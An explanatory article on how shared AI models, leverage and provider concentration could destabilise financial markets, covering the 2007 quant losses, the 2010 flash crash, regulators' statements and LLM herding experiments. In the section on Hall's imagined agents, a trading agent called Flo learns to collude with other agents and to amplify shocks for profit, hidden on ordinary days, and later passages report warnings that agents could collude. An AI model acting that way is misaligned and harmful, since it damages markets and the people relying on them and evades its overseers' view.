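# AI and financial stability: herding, correlated models and dependence on a few providers

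## How shared AI models could destabilise financial markets

Banks, insurers, investment funds and trading firms use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing range of work. Most of it is routine, such as searching documents, writing code, spotting fraud and answering customers. Some lenders also use AI to score loan applications, and trading firms feed its predictions into the algorithms that place their orders. Few firms build all of these systems themselves. They buy models and data from outside suppliers, rent cloud computing, and often start from a foundation model, which is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and other firms adapt to many uses. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, are the main kind.

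Economists and regulators worry that this common base could raise systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer support payments, lending and trading. (The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, for large-scale harms from the most capable AI models.) A bank can test a model thoroughly, find it better than the one it replaces, and still add to systemic risk if fifty other banks adopt the same model for the same reasons.

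Public discussion often conflates three mechanisms. Firms that share models or data may act alike. Borrowing and a shortage of buyers may then magnify the effects of their actions. Separately, a supplier that many firms depend on may fail and stop them all at once, regardless of price movements.

### Acting alike without copying

Herding, in the strict sense, means setting aside one's own information to follow others. A fund manager is herding if their research suggests that a share is cheap but they sell because everyone else is selling. Correlated trading is a wider term for many traders buying or selling the same things at the same time, for whatever reason. Two funds that license the same model and feed it the same news will tend to place the same orders, even if neither watches the other.

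The distinction between herding and correlated trading matters in practice. A herd can break up when a trader with strong private evidence goes the other way and others notice. Traders who share a model have no such evidence, because their analysis agreed from the start. Hiding traders' positions from one another might reduce herding, but it would not stop a shared model from leading them to the same trades. Officials and journalists often call both "herding". Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* describes herding as people relying on the same information and so responding similarly, which is, strictly, correlated trading.

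A monoculture is a state in which many firms rely on the same or very similar models or data, and so share the same errors. The term comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argued that automation pushes finance towards monoculture because it favours standardised, best-of-breed methods, so firms that each choose what works best end up using much the same methods.

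*Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (Gensler and Bailey, 2020) is the best-known early statement of the argument. Gary Gensler, then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote it with his research assistant, Lily Bailey. The paper is about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which also underlies today's large language models. Gensler and Bailey expected its broad adoption to increase uniformity, tie firms more closely together and open gaps in regulation, and they described five ways this could make the financial system fragile.

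Shared data is the most direct way AI models could destabilise markets. Industries tend to settle on a few dominant datasets, as route planning has on Google's maps and its affiliate Waze. Gensler and Bailey wrote that models built on the same data are "likely to generate highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep." They compared the use of similar model designs to the years before 2008, when investors in complex mortgage securities relied on the same three credit rating agencies, so the agencies' mistakes affected many portfolios. They also thought that deep learning models' sensitivity could make rare, extreme events more common.

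Regulation is another pathway, partly because firms adopt AI at different speeds. Lightly regulated start-ups can move faster than large banks, and risky business may shift to them. Supervisors can also encourage uniformity. Universität Hamburg's (2021) summary of the paper describes a trade-off between the need for explainable models and incentives towards uniformity. In response, Gensler and Bailey proposed that supervisors offer several ways to comply. The two remaining pathways are coordination between algorithms at different firms, which supervisors might recognise only after the event, and user interfaces. If many banks and brokers use similar chatbots to advise customers, those customers may all move into or out of the same asset class.

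Gensler and Bailey's reasons for expecting uniformity mostly concern supply: dominant datasets, standardised software, and a dependence on data aggregators and "AI-as-a-Service" providers, which Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* quotes from their list of risk factors. Their case rests on mechanism and historical analogy. In the abstract, they write that deep learning "may" lead to fragility, but Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes a firmer conclusion, that deep learning "is likely to increase systemic risks."

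### The risk floor

Large markets can normally tolerate many individual errors because one trader's mistake offsets another's. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) specify when this stops working. They split each trader's action into two parts. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, buying in response to the $20 gap is corrective, since it moves the price towards the true value. The rest of the action, such as a reaction to a short-term trend or a popular story, is the residual. Agreement in the corrective part is helpful, but residuals that point the same way are dangerous because they don't offset each other.

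Suppose that N traders each make an error with variance s², and that the correlation between any two errors is r. The variance of their average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of s² each, and N(N − 1) ordered pairs of traders with a covariance of rs² each. So:

Variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

As traders join the market, the term (1 − r)s²/N shrinks towards zero, leaving only r·s². This is the risk floor, the variation in traders' average action that remains however many traders are added, because their errors are correlated.

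Suppose each trader's error has variance s² = 1 and the correlation between any two traders' errors is r = 0.2, which is fairly modest. With 10 traders, the variance of the average error is 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28. With 1,000 traders, it is still about 0.20. If the errors were independent, the variances would be 0.1 and 0.001. A thousand traders whose errors correlate at 0.2 therefore cancel out one another's mistakes about as well as five independent traders would.

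The formula gives every trader the same weight and holds r constant, but Daníelsson and colleagues emphasise that behaviour synchronises under stress, as many firms hit their risk limits and capital requirements together. A correlation that supervisors measure in a calm year may therefore understate the correlation under stress. The risk floor implies that prices stray further from true values than they otherwise would, but this alone does not imply a crash, because nothing in the formula makes those deviations reinforce themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) proves, within its own model of a market with AI traders, that correlated signals alone produce excess volatility but no amplification without some feedback from prices.

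### Leverage, thin markets and forced sales

Amplification occurs when a price fall forces or prompts further sales, which push the price down again. Leverage, which means investing with borrowed money, usually drives it.

Suppose a fund has assets of 100 and debt of 90. Its capital is 10, so its leverage is ten times, and its lenders or its own rules hold it to that ratio. If the assets lose 2% of their value, they are worth 98 and the capital falls to 8. At ten times leverage, capital of 8 supports only 80 of assets, so the fund must sell 18 and use the money to repay debt. At five times leverage, the same loss would force it to sell only 8.

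The effect of these sales depends on liquidity, meaning how easily buyers can absorb them. One fund selling 18 in a deep market will hardly move the price. But suppose many funds hold the same assets because their models recommended them, and their joint selling pushes the price down another 1%. Each fund's remaining 80 loses 0.8, and each must sell a further 7.2. If price moves stay in proportion to sales, the next round is smaller again, at about 2.6, and the spiral dies out. In a thinner market, where the original sales push the price down by 4%, each fund loses 3.2 and must sell 28.8, so the spiral grows because each fund sells more than it did the first time.

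Similar models matter here because they determine how many funds are in this position at once. Whether a crash follows depends on leverage and liquidity. Writers on AI often cite two earlier episodes involving ordinary algorithms. In August 2007, quantitative hedge funds suffered simultaneous losses, and in the flash crash of May 2010, prices fell very fast and steeply, then largely recovered within minutes.

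Economists often summarise such feedback as a multiplier. If each unit of loss causes a further k units, with k below 1, the total is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k). Meng and Chen put k between 0.15 and 0.35 for AI in US markets, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. The feedback they study comes from AI systems retraining on prices that their own earlier predictions have moved, rather than from debt. Their estimate deserves caution because they infer the share of institutions using AI from the growing similarity of fund holdings, and they acknowledge not having identified the strength of the feedback causally.

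The size of the initial loss is a poor guide to how much damage follows. Daníelsson and colleagues note that the US share price crash of 19 October 1987 wiped out about $600 billion with practically no effect on the real economy. Losses on subprime mortgages would have stayed below $250 billion even on extreme assumptions, yet the threat of them crippled the financial system in 2008. They attribute the difference to 2008 having caught everyone unprepared. A later paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023), traces every crisis to the same vulnerabilities: high leverage, a rush for the most liquid assets in times of stress, and a system too opaque for its members to trust one another.

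### Speed and the incentive to sell first

Firms sell not only when they are forced to, but also when they expect others to sell. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use game theory to examine how AI affects this incentive. They find that AI makes crises faster and more severe through superior information processing, common data, speed and strategic complementarities. Strategic complementarities arise when an action becomes more beneficial as more people take it, as in a bank run.

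In an invented example, two banks hold the same asset after a shock. If both keep it, the shock passes and each ends up with 100. If one sells early, it gets 95 and the other is left with 85. If both sell, each gets 90. Each bank therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, selling becomes the better choice once a bank thinks the other is more likely than not to sell. If both banks think so, both sell and end up worse off than if they had kept the asset.

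Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems that interact with one another to face the same pre-emptive runs as human bankers, because such runs occur even among fully rational players. According to VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, AI shortens stress that might once have taken days or weeks to minutes or hours, which leaves a central bank little time to calm markets. A shared model may also change banks' expectations, because a bank that knows its rival uses the same system has reason to take a recommendation to sell as a sign that the rival is about to sell too.

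The same reasoning can also steady a market. If two banks share a model that recommends holding, each has equally good reason to expect the other to hold. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a lecture for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Danielsson (2025) made the related point that when a shock is not too serious, a bank does best to absorb it or even trade against it. According to the VoxEU column, AI may likewise stabilise the system or endanger it, depending on the severity of the event and the objectives that firms set. One plausible result is a market that absorbs small shocks better than before but handles large ones worse. If so, several quiet years would be weak evidence of safety.

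### Hall's two trading agents

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) and a former trader, illustrated the argument in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) with two imagined trading algorithms, Val and Flo, built on deep neural networks. Both are AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can take actions such as placing orders.

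Val finds assets whose price differs from their fair value better than people can, so investors move their money to it and human traders leave. Hall had seen this happen on a smaller scale, when machines took over rapid trading on US employment figures. The market becomes more efficient in calm times, but Hall feared that it would also become brittle, for two reasons. First, a tiny change in input can flip a neural network's output. Researchers altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with very high confidence. If a trading model flipped from "buy" to "strong sell" in a similar way, a human supervisor would struggle to tell whether the change reflected a real insight. Second, as more capital crowds into one strategy, the profit on each trade shrinks, so traders borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital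 Management, the hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998 before the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue.

Flo is a trading agent that ignores fair value and predicts what other traders will do. If it trains alongside other agents, it might learn to collude with them without anyone intending it. It might also learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and so act to amplify any shock. This tendency could stay hidden on ordinary days. Unlike Val, which does damage when it fails, Flo does damage by achieving the goal its owner set. More accurate models would not help, and in principle neither would greater variety among them.

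Hall presented this as a thought experiment and a personal view, and stressed that it concerned possible future systems rather than anything visible in markets at the time. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning more directly that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity. The threat to liquidity matters for forced sales, which do the most harm when the usual buyers withdraw.

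### When a shared supplier fails

A supplier's failure can spread disruption without any trading decision. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a scenario in which banks rely on outside vendors' AI models for customer-facing functions. If one or several key models go down, many banks may be unable to deliver vital services such as time-critical payments. A faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused a milder disruption of this kind in July 2024, interrupting some banking and payment services, though no AI was involved.

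Danielsson and Uthemann explain that AI suppliers might be few because computing power, skilled staff and data are scarce, and because a supplier's costs per customer fall as it grows. Having only a handful of large vendors raises the chance of both a monoculture and a joint outage, but either problem can occur without the other. A single cloud company could host a thousand quite different models. If ten cloud companies all hosted the same model, no single outage would affect all their customers, but an error in the model could. Switching cloud provider therefore does not necessarily make a firm's trading more independent.

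### Could AI make markets more diverse?

The main objection to the monoculture argument is that firms have strong reasons to be different. A fund that follows the same signal as everyone else trades late and at poor prices. So firms adapt the models they buy, add their own data, and train for different time horizons and clients. Hall accepted that even a market with no human traders might be just as diverse as today's, and thought that AI could well increase diversity at first. The Bank of England cites the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, as saying that investment managers who use AI to customise portfolios might lower market correlations. Better risk management could also leave fewer leveraged firms exposed when prices move.

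Adapting a shared model may change it less than it seems to. In *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a paper on the Bank of England's website, models that shared training data and differed only in minor settings gave similar predictions but different explanations for them. A supervisor who compared two firms' explanations could conclude that the firms think differently when they would place the same trades. The test covered only small differences, though, and a firm with its own data and a longer horizon differs much more from its rivals. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) assumes that adapted versions of a common foundation model are likely to inherit its defects.

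Switching to a different developer may not help much either. Ross and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data, or tuning towards the answers people prefer, could lead capable models from separate companies to give similar responses, though they leave the cause to future work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, 2025) finds that accurate models share errors across providers. Hall's own reply was that once traders agree on the best way to build a model, nobody has a financial reason to fund the alternatives.

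The two sides disagree about the size of r. The objection gives good reason to think r is well below 1, but even a low r creates a risk floor. At r = 0.05, the errors of a thousand traders cancel only about as well as those of twenty independent traders. Human traders are not independent either, since they read the same news, attend the same business schools and obey the same risk rules. AI raises the floor only if it makes traders' errors larger or more alike than they already were, and whether it does cannot be settled from first principles.

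### What the regulators concluded

Official bodies have taken up the argument cautiously. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB assesses the financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (November 2024) singled out four AI-related vulnerabilities that may increase systemic risk: market correlations, third-party dependence and provider concentration, cyber risk, and weaknesses in models, data and governance. The FSB judged that existing rules already address many of these vulnerabilities, but said that limited data on how firms use AI made them hard to monitor. It mainly recommended better data, a review of whether current rules suffice, and stronger supervisory skills.

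The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) said in April 2025 that AI-driven trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions, either because they rely on a few widely used models or datasets or because their models converge on similar designs. Those positions could worsen fire sales, the hurried selling of assets at depressed prices, because individual firms may not consider the combined effect of their actions. The FPC also described a similar risk in lending, where an unnoticed flaw in a common open-source component could lead many banks to misprice credit at once. But it called the practical implications for markets uncertain, noted that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widely used, and committed to monitoring the risks. Market participants consulted by the International Monetary Fund had ranked herding and market concentration as the top risk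 from generative AI in capital markets, though this reflects their concerns and is not evidence that trading has become more correlated.

Attention has since moved to AI agents, which Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June. She said that agents could amplify volatility during market stress if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts, and that they may need tighter regulation, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). When the FPC returned to the question that November, it examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, and warned that they could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns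 over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

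## Evidence from past crashes and present-day markets

People who warn about AI trading often cite the losses at quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 and the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Computer models drove much of the trading in both episodes, but the funds in 2007 used statistical methods that predate today's AI, and the selling program in 2010 followed a simple rule. Both episodes are evidence about crowding, leverage and liquidity, which matter whatever kind of model places the orders. There is less direct evidence on AI, and most of it comes from small funds and short periods.

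### August 2007: many funds in the same positions

The funds that lost most in 2007 were market-neutral. Such a fund buys shares that its model predicts will do well and sells short an equal value of shares that it predicts will do badly, so a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on it. These funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, although the main share indices rose. They lost more on Thursday, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell almost 3%, and recovered part of their losses on Friday. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds in the industry lost 5% to 30% for the month.

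Hedge funds rarely disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the week using a simple trading rule from academic work of 1990 as a stand-in for the funds' strategies. The rule was to buy the previous day's worst-performing US shares each day and sell short the best. They estimated that funds using such a strategy needed leverage of about 8 to 1, meaning $4 of shares bought and $4 sold short for each $1 of capital.

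| August 2007 | Return at ordinary 2:1 leverage | Return at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

A leveraged fund that held its positions all week would have lost less than 2%, while one that sold out on Thursday evening would have lost about a quarter of its capital and missed the rebound.

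The rebound is the best clue to the cause, because bad news about the companies themselves would have kept prices down. Khandani and Lo inferred that one or more large market-neutral funds had quickly closed their positions, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related credit. These trades moved prices against every fund that held similar positions. Many of these funds then cut their own positions to stay within their risk limits, which continued the forced-sale spiral.

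Khandani and Lo gave two reasons for the overlap. Funds searched the same historical data and so found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to outperform. Many also used standard risk models from the same few vendors. Competition had also pushed up leverage. The rule's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and by then a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 to match the rule's 1998 return. The same rule showed little or no sign of stress in August 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was failing. Khandani and Lo thought this might be partly because such strategies had less money and less leverage then.

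August 2007 therefore supports the claim that crowded, leveraged positions can turn one firm's sale into losses for many, but the evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo called their hypotheses tentative. Their follow-up paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), found that the trouble had begun in July. It also simulated market-making (standing ready to buy and sell at all times) and found that this lost money in the crisis week but made money before and after. They concluded that market makers had suddenly withdrawn capital from 8 August, so a shortage of liquidity probably deepened the losses.

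### 6 May 2010: automated selling and vanishing buyers

Liquidity played the central role in the flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from an account published in September 2010 by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Worries about European debt had already unsettled markets when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

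High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds or less, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold much stock for long, so they soon sold too. Their trading raised the volume, which led the program to send more sell orders, CNNMoney (2010) reported. In 14 seconds just before the low, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The same contracts were circulating among the same firms, so the high volume gave a false impression of liquidity. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

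At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after the pause because their buyers had also withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

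Using the exchange's records, Kirilenko and colleagues classed only 16 of 15,422 accounts as high-frequency traders, yet these accounts produced 29% of the day's volume. Their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. In statistical tests, the researchers found almost no change in how these traders managed their holdings while prices fell. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse through their usual practice of taking the last contracts available at a price just before it moves. On a calm day this has little lasting effect, but when prices are falling it speeds the fall and makes it costlier for slower market makers to stay in the market.

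The role of the large sale is disputed. CME Group (2010) replied that the sale was genuine hedging and that CME's markets had worked properly. The full order equalled about 1.3% of the E-mini contracts traded that day, which suggests that market conditions mattered as well as the order's size.

The flash crash supports the amplification part of the argument, because automated traders following simple rules reacted to one another faster than new buyers could arrive. It offers little support for the monoculture part, because the seller and the high-frequency traders used quite different strategies. The crash was also brief, and Kirilenko and colleagues thought such events probably do little to impair the market's ability to allocate resources and risk, so a flash crash alone is far from a systemic crisis.

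### What AI-driven funds have done so far

The most detailed official study of AI in trading is a chapter of the *Global Financial Stability Report* that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in October 2024. It examined exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that use AI to choose and weight their holdings. These funds managed less than $1 billion in total, a tiny share of the market. They traded far more often than other ETFs, and the three that the IMF studied more closely increased their trading during the market turmoil of March 2020.

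The IMF took this as some evidence that AI-driven trading could rise in times of stress. But three funds are a very small sample, and their trades may not be correlated, since two funds that trade heavily may take opposite sides. The chapter also cites a 2022 study in which AI-powered mutual funds traded less than funds with human managers, so high turnover may reflect the design of particular funds more than the use of AI.

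The IMF also found that prices were reacting faster to news. Trading in the first 45 seconds after the US Federal Reserve released its meeting minutes became a better indicator of where the S&P 500 would stand 15 minutes later. The IMF compared 15 releases before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with 15 after it. The paper appeared years before such models were widely available, so other advances in trading technology could explain much of the change.

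The record of algorithmic trading is mixed. In a sample of 235 US shares from 2007 to 2024, sudden price jumps unrelated to the wider market became rarer, which fits the view that algorithms improve liquidity in normal conditions. Order data suggested that this liquidity shrinks when volatility rises, and many trading programs cut their positions or shut down in conditions they have not encountered before. The IMF judged that the risks from AI were contained for now. It thought AI might reduce them through better risk management, deeper liquidity and closer monitoring, but warned that similar models could all move to safe assets at once in a severe shock.

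Later evidence does not settle whether AI makes funds trade more alike. At an Atlanta Fed conference in May 2026, the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky said that AI still had a relatively small presence in trading, and based his concerns about convergence on simulations (Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026)). The economist Thierry Foucault said at the same session that US share analysts' short-term forecasts had improved, while their forecasts for two or more years ahead had worsened. His research with two colleagues linked this to new kinds of data that mostly help with short-term prediction. If trading models rely on the same data, they may all judge long-term value poorly, though the research studied analysts' forecasts, not AI trading.

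The month after the conference, Breeden said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. AI agents have therefore not yet been tested on a large scale in markets.

### Telling a shared model from shared news

More data on AI-driven funds would not automatically answer the question. Suppose that each fund's trade is the sum of a sound response to public news, which all funds share, and an error from its own model. If the news response has variance v, and the errors have variance s², correlation r and no connection to the news, then:

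Covariance between two funds' trades = v + r·s²

Researchers can measure the total covariance but not how much of it comes from news and how much from shared errors. A covariance of 0.5 might come entirely from news, which is harmless, or 0.3 might come from news and 0.2 from shared errors, which would create a risk floor. Both parts can also grow at the same time. The news part grows if AI helps every fund read company reports more accurately, because the funds' trades become more alike as they make fewer mistakes.

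Public records provide little evidence on whether using the same AI models makes funds' holdings more similar. US institutions disclose their shareholdings quarterly but need not name the models they use, and funds that choose the same model may have been similar beforehand. Meng and Chen infer AI use from similar holdings, so using their estimate to show that AI made holdings similar would be circular.

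A more convincing test would use an event that changes some funds' models and leaves the news the same for everyone. If a vendor updated its model on a known date, researchers could check whether its customers' trades became more alike than those of other funds on the same days. They would need confidential records of which firm uses which model. The IMF has urged supervisors to gather part of this information by having firms regularly map the data, models and infrastructure their AI depends on.

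### Would more varied models have prevented the 2007 losses?

Some investors see the losses of August 2007 as a reason to use AI. In the Institutional Investor column that criticised Gensler and Bailey, Angelo Calvello blamed the losses on a monoculture of decades-old models, mostly variations on linear regression. Calvello argued that neural networks are much less likely to herd because they differ in design, data and training, and adapt as they learn. Calvello co-founded a firm that sells strategies based on deep reinforcement learning, and the column contains no data on how similar such funds' holdings or returns are.

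Khandani and Lo support part of this account, since they found that standard risk models did push funds towards the same positions. But they also traced the overlap to shared historical data, and a neural network trained on the same price history may well find the same profitable patterns. As a stand-in for the funds' secret strategies, they used a trading rule that academics had published in 1990. It captured the timing of the funds' losses even though their methods were far more elaborate, so portfolios can overlap even when the models behind them differ. Khandani and Lo also expected the damage to reach managers who picked shares without quantitative models, because many of them favoured shares with the same characteristics.

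Khandani and Lo attribute the crisis more to a large fund's sudden sale than to any breakdown in the algorithms. More varied models would have helped by reducing the number of funds exposed to that sale, but they would not have removed the funds' leverage or need for cash. Adaptive models might even have joined the selling if they had learned to cut risk after large losses, as many managers did that week.

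### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Making traders behave differently from one another is hard, so exchanges also rely on rules that slow them all down. A circuit breaker halts trading when the price moves more than a set amount from a reference, such as the previous day's close. During the halt, traders can reconsider and slower buyers have time to notice the low price. The exchange may then reopen with an auction, which gathers orders and matches them at a single price, so being a millisecond faster brings no advantage. The CME's safeguard in 2010 was triggered by an imminent cascade of sales instead of a fixed fall in price, but it served the same purpose. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of such short pauses, and after the crash US regulators introduced halts for individual shares.

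A trading halt in one market can shift the pressure to another. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that were moving sharply, but rival exchanges did not. Regulators initially thought this mismatch had made matters worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. Even the successful pause in futures trading briefly broke the link between futures and share prices, according to *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* (2011). Traders who expect a limit to take effect may also sell before it does. The IMF warned that poorly designed circuit breakers can increase volatility, and suggested that existing ones might need new settings for AI-driven markets.

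Some crises would not trigger a circuit breaker tied to a fall in a stock index. On 7 and 8 August 2007, the S&P 500 was rising while market-neutral funds were losing heavily. Even if trading is halted, a fund that owes its lender cash must still sell when trading resumes, and firms that share a model may return with the same orders. A halt helps only if it brings in buyers with a different view and money to spend.

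In June 2026 Breeden asked whether AI trading needs guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, able to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown." A circuit breaker responds to prices and halts everyone, whereas a kill switch usually stops a particular program or firm from trading. To use a kill switch against a faulty shared model, authorities would need to find out quickly which firms were running it. They would also risk removing buyers along with sellers. If AI systems supplied much of the market's liquidity, switching them off in a crash could repeat the withdrawal of liquidity that deepened the losses of 2007 and 2010.

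Breeden left the question open and raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. In April 2026 the Bank of England had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, pointing to its scenario analysis and simulations (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). It is now experimenting with simulated markets, together with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

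## Experiments with AI traders

In an experiment, researchers know which model places each order, what information it received and what the asset is really worth. They can therefore distinguish errors the models share from reactions to the same news, which is rarely possible with market records. However, the experiments are less realistic than actual markets. Most use a single imaginary asset and leave out the borrowing that turns losses into forced sales.

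### A herding game for language models

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether LLMs herd in the strict sense. The two Federal Reserve economists repeated an experiment Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded one imaginary asset, but used AI agents in place of the professionals.

Eight traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. They know that a private signal, white or blue, points to the true value 70% of the time, with white suggesting 100. They also see the earlier trades and the price, which starts at 50. In each round, every trader decides whether to buy, sell or stay out if the signal is white, and separately what to do if it is blue. A computer then picks one trader, draws that trader's signal and carries out the matching decision, and a computerised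 market maker adjusts the price. Traders are following the signal if they buy on white and sell on blue, and herding if they buy whatever the colour after a run of purchases.

The game has two main versions. In the first, the price fully reflects the information in past trades, so traders always do best by following their own signal. In the second, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that any news has arrived, so it moves the price slowly. A trader with a signal knows that news has arrived. After several purchases, the asset can therefore be a bargain even for a trader with a bad signal, who then does better by following the herd and buying.

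| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: followed the signal | 46% | 61% | 56% |
| Version 1: herded | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Version 2: followed the signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Version 2: herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives the result as 61–97% for the models and 46–51% for people. These figures match the original study, but each endpoint of these ranges is an average for one version of the game, and the AI figures are also averaged across four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In the first version, the models ranged from 37% to 98%, and two of the four followed their signals less often than the professionals did, mostly because they stayed out of the market on one of the colours.

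Herding was also rare among the professionals, at 5–6% of decisions, according to figures Hansen and Lee (2026) added in a later draft. The models herded less, but the difference is much smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

The models avoided herding largely because they ignored the other traders. In one round of the second version, four traders had bought, one had sold, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, as the signal alone implies, so it chose to buy on white and sell on blue. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was right either way. The same habit cost money in the first version, where some agents bought at 15.52 on a bad signal after four sales in a row, because the signal alone implied a value of 30. In about 63% of their written explanations, the models valued the asset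 from the signal alone, though these explanations may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

### What instructions change

Hansen and Lee told the models to earn as much as possible in the role of a professional trader, a robo-adviser or a perfectly rational agent, but the models' behaviour barely changed. It also changed little when the play money became worthless or worth £1 million a unit.

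The agents herded when the prompt stated, round by round, that the best move was to follow the herd whatever the signal. In the second version, agents with this prompt herded in 47% of decisions, while herding was profitable in 82%, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units. Nova Pro still never herded in that version. The prompt that produced herding specified the profitable trade, so it is imprecise to say that the models herd when told to maximise profit. A real trading firm could not write such a prompt, because it does not know in advance when the crowd is right. Hansen and Lee use the prompt as a stand-in for the fine-tuning that a firm might do instead.

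Nagaraj and Lee conclude that AI agents' tendency to herd depends on the operator's instructions, and they show why a change in that tendency could matter. Suppose each agent adds to its own action a fraction λ of the other agents' average action. As with price feedback, this multiplies the average action by 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 on a calm day to 0.6 in a crisis, the multiplier doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 for every agent at once, even if each runs on a different model. According to Nagaraj and Lee, no experiment has yet tested the conjecture that AI agents defer more to one another under stress.

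Experiments on price bubbles have also had mixed results. Hansen and Lee cite one in which LLM traders kept prices near fundamental value, and another with a similar result that changed with the prompts and settings. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with LLM traders can behave in many different ways, which makes it hard to predict whether a bubble will form.

In another test directly relevant to monoculture, Hansen and Lee relabelled the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad, against the usual convention. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. All the agents running on Claude 3.5 made the same mistake without copying one another.

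### How alike are different models' errors?

Ross and colleagues, who derived the risk floor, also tried to measure it. They gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, varying the gap between price and fair value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. Then, for each of the 21 pairs of models, they compared the residuals, the parts of the trades that the price gap did not explain.

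Pairs of more capable models had more closely matched residuals, whether capability was measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test, or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. The estimated risk floor was 0.010, against a variance of 0.021 for a single model. The ratio gives an average correlation of about 0.48, so errors across a crowd of such models would cancel only about as well as errors across two independent models.

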